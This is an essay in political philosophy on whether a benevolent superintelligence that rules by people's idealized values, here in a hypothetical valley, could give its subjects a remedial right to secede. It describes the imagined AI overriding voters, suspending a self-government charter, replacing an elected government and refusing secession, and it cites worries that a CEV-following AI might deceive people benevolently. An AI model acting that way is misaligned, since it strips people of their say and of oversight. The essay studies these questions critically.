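# Whether Paternalism by a Benevolent Superintelligence Could Justify Secession

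## Remedial secession, paternalism and idealized values

Secession is the withdrawal of a group from a state together with the territory it lives on, usually to found a new state there. It differs from emigration, in which people leave without taking territory, and from revolution, in which people try to replace a government rather than leave its rule. Philosophers long neglected the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, they may have turned to it simply because secession attempts and successes had become more frequent. Under remedial theories, the strictest they produced, a group may secede without its ruler's agreement only after the ruler has done it a grave injustice. The political philosopher Allen Buchanan developed the most prominent version.

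Buchanan had human governments in mind, and they often rule badly. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of any person or human institution across a broad range of fields, might not. If such a system governed without massacres, hunger or censorship, but acted on what its subjects would want if they were wiser and better informed, even when they actually wanted something else, could they suffer an injustice grave enough to give them a right to secede? The answer depends largely on what a right to secede is, and on whether what people would want can replace what they do want.

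### What a right to secede amounts to

Norway's departure from Sweden in 1905 was a consensual secession, because Sweden negotiated and accepted the loss of territory. Consent can also come through a constitution, and Ethiopia's allows secession after two supermajority votes and a waiting period. Secession is unilateral when the group has neither the state's consent nor constitutional sanction. Unilateral secession is more common and more likely to lead to large-scale violence, so a theory of it is most urgent. Remedial theories restrict only unilateral secession, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Secession* point out, their defenders can accept consensual secessions as morally permissible. The puzzle about a benevolent superintelligence therefore arises only if it refuses a region's request to leave.

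Calling a unilateral secession rightful may mean only that the group has a moral permission to secede, so its members do nothing wrong by leaving. It may also mean that the group has a claim-right, which gives everyone else, including the old state, a duty not to interfere. A group can have the permission without the claim-right. Two people who spot the same coin on the pavement may both try to pick it up, and neither has to hold back for the other. Similarly, a group might be free to try to secede while its government was free to try to stop it. Philosophers writing on secession rarely make this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and when they appeal to intuitions about hypothetical secessions, it is often unclear which of the two the intuitions support.

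As *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* explains Buchanan's view, a group that claims the right to create its own state claims both that it is morally justified in trying and that others may not interfere. This is stronger than a mere permission to secede, and the difference matters more than usual under a superintelligence. A ruler that powerful could presumably prevent any secession it was morally free to prevent, so permission alone would do very little for its subjects.

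Even a claim-right can have limits. An absolute right to secede is hard to believe in, because it would oblige others to let a group go whatever the consequences, even a regional war. A pro tanto right is more plausible. It is a real right, but weighty enough considerations can defeat it. Anyone who wants to override it still has to say what those considerations are.

Pavlović, Pavković and Đurković (2025), who are critics of remedial theories, summarize the core claim of these theories in *Nations, corrective justice and state creation*: a group gains the right to secede when the state wrongs it, provided that certain other conditions, which vary by theorist, also hold. This right is modeled on the right of revolution. Nobody has a standing right to overthrow a government, but people may acquire one when the government persistently violates their other rights and nothing milder will help.

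Remedial theories of secession rest on a view about legitimacy, a ruler's moral permission to govern a population and its territory. On this view, a sufficiently just state has legitimacy over willing and unwilling citizens alike, and loses it only by committing sufficiently serious injustices. Buchanan names three: large-scale violations of basic human rights, the unjust annexation of a legitimate state's territory, and the persistent violation of autonomy agreements, which are binding promises that a group within a larger order will govern some of its own affairs. In this report, a "grievance" is an injustice that is serious enough under the theory being discussed.

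Remedial theorists disagree about which injustices belong on this list. A stricter theory would keep only mass violations of human rights, while *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) adds a state's failure to respect a nation's internal self-determination, meaning its control over its own institutions within the larger state. The difference matters a good deal when the ruler never kills or tortures anyone. Choice theories, which base the right to secede on a majority's decision, and nationalist theories, which base it on nationhood, require no injustice.

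### Interference for people's own good

Paternalism is interference with people's choices, against their will, for their own good. Stock examples are compulsory motorcycle helmets and a doctor keeping a diagnosis from a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

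The word "only" is hard to apply in ordinary politics because legislators tend to have several reasons at once. A drug ban, for example, may protect both users and their neighbours. A hypothetical superintelligence is easier to handle because one can stipulate that it has no other motive.

The three conditions define paternalism without settling whether a particular paternalistic act is unjust. Many such acts are not unjust, or only slightly. Helmet laws are paternalistic, for example, but no remedial theorist would accept them as grounds for secession. A superintelligence that overrides people for their own good is paternalistic by definition, but concluding that its subjects may secede requires a further argument that paternalism can become a grievance.

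How bad an interference is may depend on the kind of mistake it corrects. A weak paternalist will interfere when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, one may hold him back. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, his mistake, if it is one, is about values, and only a strong paternalist would stop him.

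Soft paternalism permits interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In John Stuart Mill's example, a person is about to walk on to a damaged bridge and cannot be warned. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knew the bridge was damaged, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes prevent him from crossing even then.

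One defense of paternalism holds that interference is permissible if all of us would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For instance, people who know they are liable to depression might all agree to short-term interventions against suicide. AI researchers have discussed a related but much more ambitious idea for two decades.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal the makers of a superintelligence should give it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred wrongly believes it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky thinks that in another sense he wants box B, and calls this kind of wanting Fred's volition. Fred would have picked box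 B had he known where the diamond was. If he gets box A, he will open it, find nothing and wish he had chosen differently, so someone who hands it to him because he asked for it has not really helped him.

Fred's request for box A expresses his present wishes, given the knowledge and character he has. His volition reflects his idealized values, which are what he would want if he knew more, thought more clearly and were more the person he wishes to be.

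Knowing what Fred would want does not settle what one may do to him. Yudkowsky considers advising him to ask for box B, letting him look inside the boxes, giving him B regardless, destroying box A with a flamethrower, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make his mistake and learn from it. Letting Fred look inside leaves the choice with him, but destroying box A takes it away, so two people could agree completely about his idealized values and still disagree about whether to destroy the box.

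The boxes are an easy case because the Fred who knows where the diamond is closely resembles the actual Fred. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it is to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the wish became obvious to him in retrospect. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

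In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to be free of it one day. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, and counts this as a medium-distance judgment. The correction extends to Fred's character, though in a direction he endorses. Idealized values therefore fit badly into the division between weak and strong paternalism. A ruler who follows them may be interfering with the ends a person has now, while only removing mistakes by the standard of what that person would want.

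Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on the idealized values of humanity as a whole where these agree. These are the values people would have if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, idealizes a person in three ways: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with perhaps more self-control. In its example, nearly everyone so idealized would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. They may never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not intervene there. The AI would not simply follow the majority, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one of 60%.

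Yudkowsky's argument does not justify paternalism by human rulers. He thinks a person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend, Fred, says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it, and one should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky treats a superintelligence differently. He thinks a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred insisted, would not be helping Fred. He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to choose a few understandable background rules rather than optimize the details of individual lives, but he left that choice to the volition.

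CEV remains a contested reference point. Arbital reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and advises against it for a first attempt. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also favors an idealized target over the preferences people reveal by their choices, but objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. It argues for a floor of honesty and predictable rules that even idealized wishes could not override. The same objection applies to a ruler who would break a promise of self-government on concluding that the idealized wishes of the governed endorsed breaking it.

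### The valley case

Two million people live in a valley, one region of a larger order that a superintelligence governs. It keeps them safe and fed, and they are free to speak. In three votes over ten years, 71% chose to leave. The superintelligence has not let them go. Four of its acts are in dispute:

- It forbids a dangerous pilgrimage that most of them value.
- It is phasing out schooling in their language.
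- It has suspended a charter that promised them control of schools, health and family law.
- It replaced their elected government without a vote.

The superintelligence says, correctly or not, that their idealized selves would approve of all four.

"Correctly or not" covers two different situations. If the claim is false, the superintelligence is a well-meaning ruler that has misjudged its subjects, as some human rulers have. If the claim is true, the people of the valley are in something like Fred's position, protesting because someone has handed them box B, and their right to secede is much harder to defend. The claim also goes further than CEV alone would support, because CEV concerns what humanity would agree on, and humanity's idealized values might include nothing about the valley's schools.

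The votes express present wishes. On the philosopher Christopher Wellman's choice theory, they would largely establish a right to secede, because they show that a majority in the territory wants independence. It would remain to show that the valley could run a working state and that the rest of the order could function without it. On a remedial theory, the votes alone establish no right, since 71% of a population may simply be tired of a just ruler, and a just ruler keeps its territory. It is less clear whether the superintelligence is a just ruler, because the valley's people did not elect it, and *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* reports that, on Buchanan's account, the states that keep their territory are those that adequately protect human rights, democracy and justice.

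The four acts also differ in how closely they match the grounds on Buchanan's list. The charter is an autonomy agreement, so its suspension at least resembles one of them. The removal of the elected government might count as part of an unjust annexation, depending on what sort of government it was and how the valley became part of the larger order. The list doesn't mention pilgrimages or the language of schools, so a case based on the pilgrimage ban or the school policy would have to show that it violates a basic human right.

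Remedial theorists wrote about human states, and there seems to be no published work on whether a benevolent superintelligence could give its subjects a remedial right to secede. The closest discussions address related questions. *Positive Alignment: Artificial Intelligence for Human Flourishing* (2026) examines when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The same questions would arise in a dispute over secession from a paternalistic superintelligence, but the paper considers them for one person and one machine, with no territory at stake.

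Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence in a limited governing role that human institutions could suspend or dissolve and would have to renew periodically. Rost finds structural failures on four of six tests of acceptable authority, even assuming the system is trying to fulfil its mandate. Rost also notes that no established literature directly addresses such a role. The valley's ruler is under none of those limits. An answer for the valley has to draw on the literature about secession and the literature about AI.

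One position is that only certain acts by a ruler give people a right to secede, and that they do so whatever the ruler's motive. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might reply that a ruler who truly serves people's idealized values wrongs none of them, because they would consent to its rule under ideal conditions. Others would say that ruling people who do not accept the rule gravely wrongs them, however well they live under it.

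## Buchanan's theory: the act counts, not the motive

Allen Buchanan bases his theory of secession on a theory of who may rule. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan 2002) sets three conditions for legitimacy. The ruler must do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone it governs, it must use means that respect those rights, and it must not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler. The third condition matters mainly for takeovers.

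The first condition, doing a "credible job", is a threshold. A superintelligence that prevented nearly every murder would do far better than any human government, but on this account it would be no more legitimate than a human government that policed its streets tolerably well. Exceeding the threshold also would not excuse violating other rights. Suppose the superintelligence cut murder to almost nothing by confining, without trial, everyone it predicted would kill. It would easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because it would protect the right to life by violating the right to due process.

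A lot therefore depends on which rights are basic. For Buchanan they protect interests that make up a decent life and that people need in order to flourish. The political theorist Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, gives his list:

- life and security of the person
- freedom from slavery and involuntary servitude
- resources for subsistence
- the most fundamental rights of due process and equality before the law
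- freedom from religious persecution
- freedom of expression and of association
- freedom from persecution on grounds of ethnicity, race, gender or sexual preference

Buchanan's list of rights does not include a general right to live as one chooses, so a ruler could ban gambling, boxing and solo mountaineering for people's own good without violating any of them.

Superior knowledge does not make a ruler legitimate. Buchanan separates legitimacy from what he calls authoritativeness, an idea he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone is authoritative about a subject if other people act better when they treat that person's directives as reasons to act. A good car mechanic is authoritative about engines, but that does not entitle him to impose rules on drivers. A superintelligence might be authoritative about almost everything, including its subjects' own good, but it could not permissibly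 rule them unless it protected their rights.

Buchanan does not make consent a condition of legitimacy either. He thinks no government has, or is ever likely to have, the consent of most of its citizens, and that politics is largely about getting along where consent is lacking. Staying put is not tacit consent, since many people cannot afford to leave or have nowhere better to go. The valley's three votes for independence therefore do not undermine the superintelligence's legitimacy. But Buchanan also denies that consent is sufficient for legitimacy, so the superintelligence cannot easily become legitimate by appealing to its subjects' idealized consent.

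He replaces consent with a duty of justice. Everyone, he argues, must help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, as long as the burden is not excessive. Nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling this duty where coercion is necessary. Fulfilling it requires a body that makes and enforces law, so a ruler that meets the three conditions does not wrong people by taxing them to pay for courts and police.

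Buchanan concludes that a ruler who meets the three conditions does not violate its citizens' rights, but his premises support this only for coercion that serves the duty of justice. A climber who risks only his own life is not neglecting anyone's rights, so a ruler who forces him off the mountain cannot claim to be holding him to that duty. Paternalistic coercion needs some other defense. Even without one, the ruler stays legitimate, because the conditions concern only basic rights and how the ruler came to power. A ruler can therefore engage in a good deal of paternalism that Buchanan's argument does not justify without losing its territory.

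### Ruling without elections

On Buchanan's view, as Stilz reports it, an undemocratic state can be legitimate where democracy is infeasible or would threaten other rights. This exception is narrow. In his 2002 article, Buchanan argues that only an elected government is fully legitimate where people have the institutions to choose their government by vote and can do so without excessive risk to basic rights. His reason is that if people are equals, someone has to explain why only some of them make and enforce the laws. The laws being good doesn't explain this, but giving everyone an equal say in who governs helps to.

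A defender of the superintelligence could answer that it is not one of the equals, so its rule ranks no person above another. But people would then have an equal say only because none of them had any say.

A weaker point in Buchanan's argument is its assumption that democracies can pass laws that show equal regard for everyone's basic interests. If they can, he says, people get an equal say at no loss. If they cannot, he would have to argue that an equal say is worth having even if it meant worse protection, which he finds much harder to defend. He relies on the first assumption and says that opponents of democracy have not shown it to be false. But a superintelligence might protect basic interests better than any elected government could. Buchanan's argument still works if a democracy only has to protect them adequately. If "no loss" means no loss compared with the best ruler available,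 he would have to defend the harder claim that an equal say is worth having despite worse protection.

The exception looks hard to invoke in the valley. Its people had an elected government until the superintelligence replaced it, and they have held three votes in ten years, so democracy is feasible there. The superintelligence would have to show that elections endangered basic rights.

Suppose it cannot. Then it is not legitimate by the standard of the 2002 article, even if it violates no other right. But this does not obviously entitle the valley to secede. The absence of elections is not one of Buchanan's three grounds for secession, and the natural remedy is to hold elections, in the larger order as well as in the valley. The valley might then lose every vote on its future to a majority elsewhere. The case would be different if electoral democracy were itself a basic human right. According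 to *Civil Rights and Political Human Rights* (2009), Buchanan argues for recognizing it as one, in the minimal form of electoral representation within the state. Abolishing elections for two million people would then violate a basic right on what seems a large scale.

### Which injustices open the way out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why grave injustices should make a state lose its immunity to unilateral secession. A state has a moral claim to its territory because it provides justice to the people who live there, so it loses that claim if it gravely fails to do so.

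Buchanan's list of these injustices has grown. According to the philosopher Michel Seymour's *Secession as a Remedial Right*, most of Buchanan's writings recognize only two: systematic violations of human rights, such as the Kurds of northern Iraq suffered, and unjust annexation, such as the Soviet Union's of the Baltic states. Buchanan later added the persistent violation of agreements on self-government, for which Seymour cites Chechnya and Kosovo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Buchanan, in a personal communication in August 2021, considered as a further ground a state's failure to enter negotiations with a group that has a reasonable claim to autonomy.

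Seymour shares the remedial approach but finds Buchanan's list too conservative. He adds a right to internal self-determination, which covers a nation's economic, social and cultural development as well as its political status within the larger state. He would also limit the remedial right to nations, whereas Buchanan extends it to any cultural group that suffers the injustice.

| Version of the theory | Injustices that give a right to secede |
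|---|---|
| Austere version | Large-scale, persistent violations of basic human rights |
| Buchanan, most writings | The same, plus unjust annexation |
| Buchanan, 2004 | The same two, plus persistent violation of autonomy agreements |
| Buchanan, 2021 suggestion | The same three, plus failure to negotiate on autonomy |
| Seymour, 2007 | Buchanan's three, plus violation of a nation's internal self-determination |

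Much depends on whether the ruler must have promised anything. A second valley might have the same language and history as the first but no charter. A superintelligence that ran its schools from outside would break no agreement, so on Buchanan's three grounds the valley could complain only if the policy violated basic rights. Under his 2021 suggestion, the superintelligence would at least have to negotiate if the valley had a reasonable claim to autonomy. Seymour would say that if the valley's people are a nation, they are entitled to run their own institutions even without an agreement.

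### Whether a good motive changes the act

None of these lists includes paternalism. If a ruler governs well but overrides people's wishes for their own good, that alone does not give those people a right to secede. But the grounds are defined by what a ruler does, with no exception for kind motives. Large-scale detention without trial is a ground on every list, even when the ruler hopes to improve the detainees.

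This inference needs checking, because the lists contain only injustices, and a ruler's reasons can affect whether an act is unjust. For example, a ruler who closes a sound bridge to keep a religious minority from reaching a shrine is persecuting that minority. Closing the bridge because it was collapsing would not be persecution, though the two closures might look the same to an observer. So purpose matters to some of the rights on Buchanan's list.

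A ruler with a kind purpose can still be guilty of persecution. Suppose he closes the sound bridge to save the worshippers from what he considers a foolish religion. He is trying to stop them from practicing their religion, and his belief that they will be happier without it doesn't change that.

Reasons also matter in Buchanan's account of economic injustice. In *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995), he uses "discriminatory redistribution" to mean economic policy that systematically benefits one region at another's expense without a valid moral justification. Moving wealth from a rich region to a poor one may therefore not be unjust. But having a justification is different from having a good motive. If a finance minister taxes a rich province out of spite, there may still be a good justification for the tax, while a minister who sincerely wants to help everybody may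 have no justification for a policy. If the same holds for other injustices, it might matter whether the superintelligence is right, but its benevolence is irrelevant.

Buchanan holds that even a significant gain for society as a whole is not enough to permit religious discrimination. A paternalist would reply that this only forbids sacrificing one person for others, and leaves open whether a benevolent superintelligence could justify violating someone's basic right for that person's own good. Buchanan himself traces the importance of a right to the interests of the person who holds it, so if violating the right serves those interests better than respecting it would, there may seem to be no objection left.

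Buchanan says that the free practice of religion matters for people's freedom as well as their welfare, so a ruler who bans worship for people's own good still takes away their freedom. His second condition of legitimacy also makes no exception for violations that benefit the victim. But he was not writing about this case, and someone who thought that rights protect only welfare could avoid his conclusion.

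A ruler's motive has more to do with blame than with the right to secede. People forgive a well-meaning ruler more readily than a cruel one, and perhaps they should. But in a remedial theory, the purpose of secession is to provide a remedy for those who suffered the injustice, not to punish the ruler. A state with the best intentions can still fail to provide justice. Good intentions may even prolong the failure, since a ruler who is sure it is helping sees no reason to stop.

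### Why keep the list short?

Buchanan's practical reasons for a short list mostly concern how human states behave. One reason is that if only serious injustice exposes a state to secession, decent governments keep their territory and the others have an incentive to improve. A looser rule could make governments behave worse. In his 1995 essay, Buchanan imagines international law letting any federal unit leave after a substantial majority vote. Centralized states would hesitate to become federal, since every new province might break away, and they might restrict migration to stop a minority from becoming a local majority. Secessionists would have reason to crowd into a province, push other people out and call a vote. Buchanan points to Kansas before the American Civil War, where the prospect of a vote on slavery led supporters and opponents to try to drive each other out of the territory.

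A truly benevolent superintelligence needs no reward for being just, so the argument that a short list of grounds for secession encourages good behavior is much weaker in its case. The argument might still apply to the people who build such a system. If the system could lose territory by breaking promises of autonomy, its builders would have some reason to make it keep them.

A superintelligence that thought independence would be bad for the valley would still have a benevolent reason to refuse it autonomy, since the valley could use its own courts, schools and parliament to run a state. The perverse incentive comes from wanting to keep the territory, whatever the reason. *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* replies to Buchanan that a government with an incentive to dismantle a minority's institutions is still not justified in doing so, and that the fault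 lies with those who act on the incentive, not with the theory. This reply works better for a superintelligence than for a human state, because one can fairly expect a wise and good ruler to resist the incentive.

Buchanan's other main worry is violence. He wrote the 1995 essay during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, when secession and resistance to it had led to massive human rights violations and large numbers of refugees. A superintelligence far stronger than its subjects could presumably let a region leave peacefully. If it fought instead, it would have chosen the violence and could hardly cite it as a reason to deny the region a right to leave.

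Secession can also harm people inside the seceding region. Buchanan criticizes foreign governments for recognizing the Yugoslav republics without firmly requiring them to guarantee minority rights. The 29% of the valley who did not vote to leave could also lack such guarantees under a new government. But a short list also carries a risk of violence. Seymour argues that peoples who feel unjustly treated, but whose complaint is not on the list, may conclude that violence is their only option.

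Buchanan also thinks that citizens have obligations of distributive justice to one another and that a rich region may not leave just to escape them. He cites Katanga's attempt to leave Congo and Slovenia's departure from Yugoslavia as cases where at least some secessionists plausibly had this motive. His concern still applies under a superintelligence if the valley has something the other regions need, such as their main source of water. The concern matters much less if the superintelligence can provide plenty for everyone without the valley.

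Finally, Buchanan wanted principles that could become international law. In his earlier work he required that a principle have a real prospect of adoption by the states that make this law, and that it be acceptable to people in very different cultures. The adoption requirement makes little sense if a superintelligence makes the law for everyone, because a right against the superintelligence would pass only if the superintelligence favored it. Requiring acceptability across cultures still makes sense. Buchanan thinks human rights meet this standard, but Seymour finds his version of them too individualistic to be widely accepted outside the West.

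The claim that a state holds territory because it provides justice does not depend on these practical considerations. It explains why there should be a list of injustices that justify secession, but not why the list should be short. If denying a nation control over its own institutions is a serious injustice, as Seymour believes, then a superintelligence that does so has failed to provide the justice that gave it a claim to the territory. The practical reasons for leaving that injustice off the list are weaker for a superintelligence than for a human state, so a longer list is, oddly, easier to defend when the ruler is more benevolent and powerful.

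### The status quo objection

Critics say that Buchanan's theory favors whoever already holds power. As *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination* reports, Kai Nielsen thinks Buchanan assumes that territorial integrity comes before everything else, and he dismisses as realpolitik the test that a principle must be likely to be adopted. Margaret Moore points out that there was once no reasonable prospect of lawmakers accepting the rights of slaves and women, which was no reason to reject those rights. Seymour finds the theory more conservative than existing international law. He reads the United Nations' 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations as allowing a nation to secede over unfair representation or the denial of internal self-determination, as well as systematic human rights violations.

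The objection is more serious for a superintelligence because it might rule indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people on the losing side in a democracy can console themselves that they may win later. The valley's people lack this consolation if their ruler never leaves office and never changes its mind about what they would want.

Buchanan's defenders can reply that his theory protects only reasonably just states, not an unjust status quo. A remedial theorist can also deny that nations have a general right to secede but support generous self-government within the state, which would give many dissatisfied minorities much of what they want.

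For a human state that is a fair answer, if the state is willing to grant self-government. In the valley, the superintelligence has suspended the charter that provided self-government. A theorist who tells the valley to seek autonomy instead of independence has to say what happens if the ruler refuses autonomy too. The obvious answer is to count the refusal as a grievance. Buchanan's 2021 suggestion is close to this, and came fourteen years after Seymour proposed his amendment.

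## The view that serving idealized values wrongs no one

A remedial right to secede requires an injustice, and an injustice requires someone who suffers it. Defenders of rule by idealized values can therefore leave Buchanan's list of grounds alone and argue that nobody in the valley has suffered one. Its people may be angry with the superintelligence, but on this view they have no valid complaint. The argument has four steps:

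1. What a ruler owes people is service to what they care about.
2. People's idealized values express what they care about better than their present wishes do.
3. A ruler who acts on those values therefore does what its subjects would authorize.
4. Doing to people what they would authorize does not wrong them, so there is nothing to remedy.

The argument applies only if the superintelligence is right about people's idealized values.

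### The case for the view

The case of Fred's boxes suggested that idealized values are the better guide to what someone cares about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes another case, in which a man wants to see someone hanged until he learns that the person is the defense attorney, not the accused. His later desire seems better than his earlier one, apparently because he is better informed.

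Full-information accounts of a person's good build on cases like these. As Norlin (1995) summarizes them, these accounts roughly identify a person's good with the things she would choose for her own life once she understood her situation and her possible futures completely, in imagination as well as intellect. In Richard Brandt's version, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's version asks what a fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The difference matters because a woman who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one. Both accounts concern what is good for a person, and neither implies that anyone may force it on her.

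In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends force, at least by human governments. She imagines sitting next to someone who is about to swallow antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. In her view, letting him drink it out of respect for his decision would be gratuitously cruel. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like this one, because people reason badly about how to reach their own goals. She would ban cigarettes, because most smokers probably wish they had never started, and about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite health education and high prices.

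Conly allows coercion only when it serves a person's own values and when its benefits outweigh its harms, including how much people hate it. She also wants an elected government. She argues that all human beings reason badly, so no group of them can claim to rule the rest because it reasons better. A superintelligence might not share these flaws, in which case this argument against autocracy would not apply to it. Conly would also leave people free to choose their careers, partly because nobody can predict who will succeed, citing J. K. Rowling's twelve rejection slips. A superintelligence might predict success very well, though it would still have to weigh the harm to the people it held back.

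Joseph Raz links authority over people to their good. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them. For example, a shopper already has reason to avoid contaminated meat, and an inspector's label helps her do so more reliably than sniffing the package. Raz meant his account to cover governments and law. If people's idealized values give them reasons, and a superintelligence knows those values better than they do, it seems to pass Raz's test easily. Buchanan would say that such a ruler is authoritative but not thereby legitimate, so defenders of the view must side with Raz against Buchanan.

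Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a utilitarian blogger, argues directly for giving AI systems political power in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought. The essay argues that AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and quicker than human decision-makers, and that people already hand power to others when they elect representatives. Under the proposal, AI systems would eventually control the legal system, perhaps because digital minds would be granted political rights and come to outnumber human voters. The handoff would happen only after the systems had proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions, and an early handoff would be reversible through something like a constitutional convention.

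The essay supports the valley's ruler less than one might expect. It proposes that AI systems pursue whatever is objectively best, and fall back on a compromise among human values only if nothing is objectively best. One of its answers to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans is that billions of digital minds might benefit for every human who lost a say. That might show that the loss is worth it, but not that the person who lost a say has no complaint. The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system, which would include the valley's schools, while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

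Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition does not support the claim that people must obey a ruler because it acts on their idealized values. He offers it as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own moral views on everyone else. He writes that it would have "no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with.

### Coercion in the name of a real self

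In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin accepted that a state may sometimes be justified in coercing people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened, such as public health. He objected to the further claim that this is not coercion because the person's "real" self has already willed it. Berlin called that claim a "monstrous impersonation", which equates what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. It also makes protest useless, since the ruler can attribute every objection to the man's lower self.

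The defender can give up the claim that Berlin attacked. They can concede that the superintelligence is coercing the pilgrims and that the pilgrims' protests are really theirs, but still hold that the coercion does not wrong them. The defender can add that past rulers were free to invent a real self that suited them, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. He wanted what that mind would decide after learning and reflecting to be a matter of simple fact, which a ruler could get wrong.

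This seems to me a fair reply to Berlin, but it concedes that if the superintelligence is coercing the pilgrims, they have not authorized the ban. At most, they would authorize it, and someone has to explain why that matters.

### Consent that nobody gave

Ronald Dworkin doubted that hypothetical consent matters at all. He wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract, not even a weaker kind. Suppose a man does not know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if someone asked. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A court cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

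The example is a little unfair to the defender, because the owner would have agreed only out of ignorance, and idealization removes ignorance. But a similar example works when the owner would agree only if he knew more. Suppose a dealer knows that a painting is a fake and will soon fall apart. Its owner loves it but would gladly sell it for $100 if he knew this too. The dealer still may not take it and leave $100 on the table.

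Dworkin thought that a hypothetical agreement could at most draw attention to an independent argument, for instance that an arrangement is fair. If idealized pilgrims would accept the ban, there may be good reasons for it, but those reasons have to justify the coercion by themselves, since the appeal to consent adds nothing to them.

David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a larger role than this. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes two concerns that people conflate when they talk about autonomy. Nonalienation is about whether a person's life fits her own deepest commitments, and sovereignty is about whether she has the say over it. Suppose doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient about a blood transfusion. If she would have refused it on religious grounds, giving it to her puts her life at odds with her commitments, even though she never said no. What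 she would have said therefore matters for nonalienation, but it matters much less for sovereignty, which depends on who actually decides.

The people of the valley are conscious and have voted three times on whether to leave, so appealing to their hypothetical consent would overrule the answer they have given. The superintelligence might still claim to protect them from alienation, if the pilgrimage really conflicts with what they care about most, but it cannot claim to leave them in charge.

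People sometimes agree in advance that someone may overrule them. A man may ask a friend to hide his car keys if he gets drunk, and the friend can later point to something the man actually said. The valley's nearest equivalent is its charter, which promises that the valley will decide for itself.

Much therefore depends on what a ruler owes people. If it owes them only lives that fit their deepest commitments, it may need to know nothing more than their idealized values. But if it also owes them a say, they can have a complaint even when it is right about their values.

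### Does the idealized self speak for the actual one?

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life. Each option would make the chooser a different person, with different loves, hates, pleasures and pains, and Rosati asks how anyone can compare the options. A young woman in the valley faces this question if she can either build her life around the pilgrimage or leave it behind.

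Rosati argues that the judgments of a person's fully informed self lack authority over that person. Her reason, according to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), is that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although their ideals may conflict with those motivations. For example, a timid man who admires courage may still be timid once he knows all the facts, so his informed self may recommend a quiet life that the actual man would be ashamed of.

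Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so an account of her good can include them. Yudkowsky's formula similarly includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be. This resolves the case of the timid man, but it is less helpful with a devout pilgrim who wishes to become more devout and would regard losing her faith as a corruption, even if learning more facts had caused it. Knowing more might weaken her commitment to the pilgrimage, while becoming more the person she wishes to be would strengthen it.

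David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare possible lives fairly, an idealized self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to live as an Amish person may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and an idealized self who remembers a hundred other lives cannot experience that. The idealized self could forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is not obvious that this would produce a single judgment, or that the actual person should trust that judgment.

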